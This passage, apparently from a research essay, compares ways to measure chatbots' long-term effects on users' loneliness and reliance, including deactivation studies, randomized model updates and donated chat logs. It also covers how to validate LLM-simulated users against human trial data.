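Withdrawal can be unpleasant too. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers in South Korea asked 11 frequent users to give up language models and keep a diary. They expected this could cause stress at work, so they told participants they could quit at any time. Switching people to a neutral assistant should be easier on them, although they may still miss the old one.

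### Evidence that exposes nobody to a new risk

Researchers can pay people to stop using an ordinary assistant instead of giving them a risky one. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paying a random subset of users to stop and measuring the effects on their wellbeing. The AI deactivation study did the same with people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers screened 7,900 users, of whom 2,895 qualified and accepted the payment, and asked participants to report each day how they felt and how many people they had spent time with. According to the study's title, giving up AI reduced loneliness and increased social interaction.

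A study in which people stop using a chatbot measures only the influence that fades during the break. If people keep half of the influence from one week to the next, 94% of it will be gone after four weeks, and the study will measure nearly all of it. If they keep 95% each week, only 19% will be gone, and the study will miss most of it. A short break is therefore best for detecting effects that need constant renewal, such as taking up time that people would have spent with friends, and is poorly suited to detecting gradual changes in their values.

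If a company starts training its chatbot on whether users return a month later, researchers could also compare users before and after that model update. An update usually changes many things at once, though, and the date may coincide with an election or the start of the school year. The comparison would be much better if the company gave the update to a random half of its users first, or kept a small random group on the old version for a year. Sigerson and colleagues found that at least seven platforms already run experiments of three months or more on single features. Adding a survey about loneliness or beliefs to such an experiment would be far cheaper than building a new chatbot and recruiting 12,700 people, but it requires the company's cooperation.

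Researchers can also ask people to donate their past conversations. Chat logs are dated and cover months of ordinary use, and donors wrote them before they knew about the study. The logs are most useful when they span a known update to the chatbot. If thousands of donors became more reliant on a chatbot soon after it changed, and users of other chatbots did not, the update would be a plausible cause. Donors may have written things they never expected a researcher to read, so Mitchell and colleagues call for methods that protect privacy during the analysis.

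Mitchell and colleagues compare research methods and argue for combining them. Controlled trials can establish causes, but they lose participants and usually last only weeks. Field studies cover natural behaviour, but it is hard to establish causes from them, and companies hold most of the data. Simulations expose nobody to harm but tend to become unrealistic over long periods.

### Testing simulated users on later weeks

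Data from a long trial would allow researchers to test whether simulated users change as people do. Existing simulation studies fall far short of this. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured simulated people's personalities before and after major life events. The delayed measurement came only three unrelated turns later, and in every model the trend after retirement was the opposite of the one expected.

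A fair test would have four steps:

1. Fit the simulator to the first four weeks of data from half of the people with the immediate-rating assistant and half of those with the neutral one.
2. Save an exact copy of the simulator, then predict weeks 5 to 26 for the other half before looking at their answers.
3. Predict the results for the delayed-rating assistant, which played no part in the fitting.
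4. Report the error for each week, both for individuals and for the differences between groups.

The researchers should predict the same outcomes with simpler methods, such as assuming that nothing changes after week 4. If the simulator is no more accurate than these methods, its realistic conversations have not improved the forecast. The model behind the simulator must also have been trained before the trial, or its training data might include the results.

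Reporting the error by week matters because a small mistake about retention causes an error that grows over time. For example, each weekly session might add 1 point, and people might keep 95% of the effect each week while the simulator keeps 90%.

| Time | People | Simulated users | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Week 4 | 3.7 | 3.4 | −7% |
| Week 12 | 9.2 | 7.2 | −22% |
| Week 16, after four weeks without exposure | 7.5 | 4.7 | −37% |
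| Week 26 | 4.5 | 1.6 | −63% |

This simulator would miss nearly two thirds of the influence remaining at the last survey, but a team that validated it on the first four weeks would probably be satisfied with it.

Researchers can correct a simulator if they know its errors. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat a language model's answer as a surrogate for the human outcome. They tested this on 417 old experiments in which a website had randomly shown visitors headlines with or without a question. The questions reduced clicks, and GPT-4o mini's raw predictions recovered 39% of that effect. The best correction, which used human data to learn how predicted clicks related to real ones, recovered about two thirds, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

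Such a correction works only if two conditions hold. The model's answer, together with what researchers know about the person, must capture everything about the treatment that affects the human outcome. The relationship between the model's answers and people's answers must be the same in the new setting as in the old one. Persson and colleagues point out that long-term outcomes need a second stand-in, because the simulator predicts a short-term response, which must then predict the long-term outcome. If each step recovers 80% of the true effect, the two steps recover only 64%.

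A correction learned in week 4 may also be wrong by week 12, as in the table. Researchers would need human data from the later weeks to update it, and they wouldn't have that data for a new kind of assistant. Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can confirm a simulator's validity for a truly new treatment without human outcomes. They suggest a larger human pilot when the treatment is more novel or a wrong decision would do more harm. Both conditions apply to a new training method for a chatbot with millions of users.

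In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) similarly consider simulated participants useful for exploration, such as choosing which designs to test on people, but not enough to confirm a result. Even small errors in a simulator can mislead researchers if they are related to what is being studied. Suppose a simulator overstates people's reliance on the delayed-rating assistant by 0.05 standard deviations and understates their reliance on the immediate-rating one by the same amount. Its average error is zero, but its estimate of the effect of the horizon is wrong by 0.10 standard deviations, twice the smallest effect the trial could detect.

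Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine human and simulated answers. In the simplest version, researchers average a large number of simulated answers, then subtract the simulator's average error, measured on people whose real answers they have. This removes the bias, at least in large samples, but so far it has done little to reduce the number of people researchers need to recruit. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. The same gain would lower the smallest effect that the crossed trial could detect from 0.050 to about 0.047.
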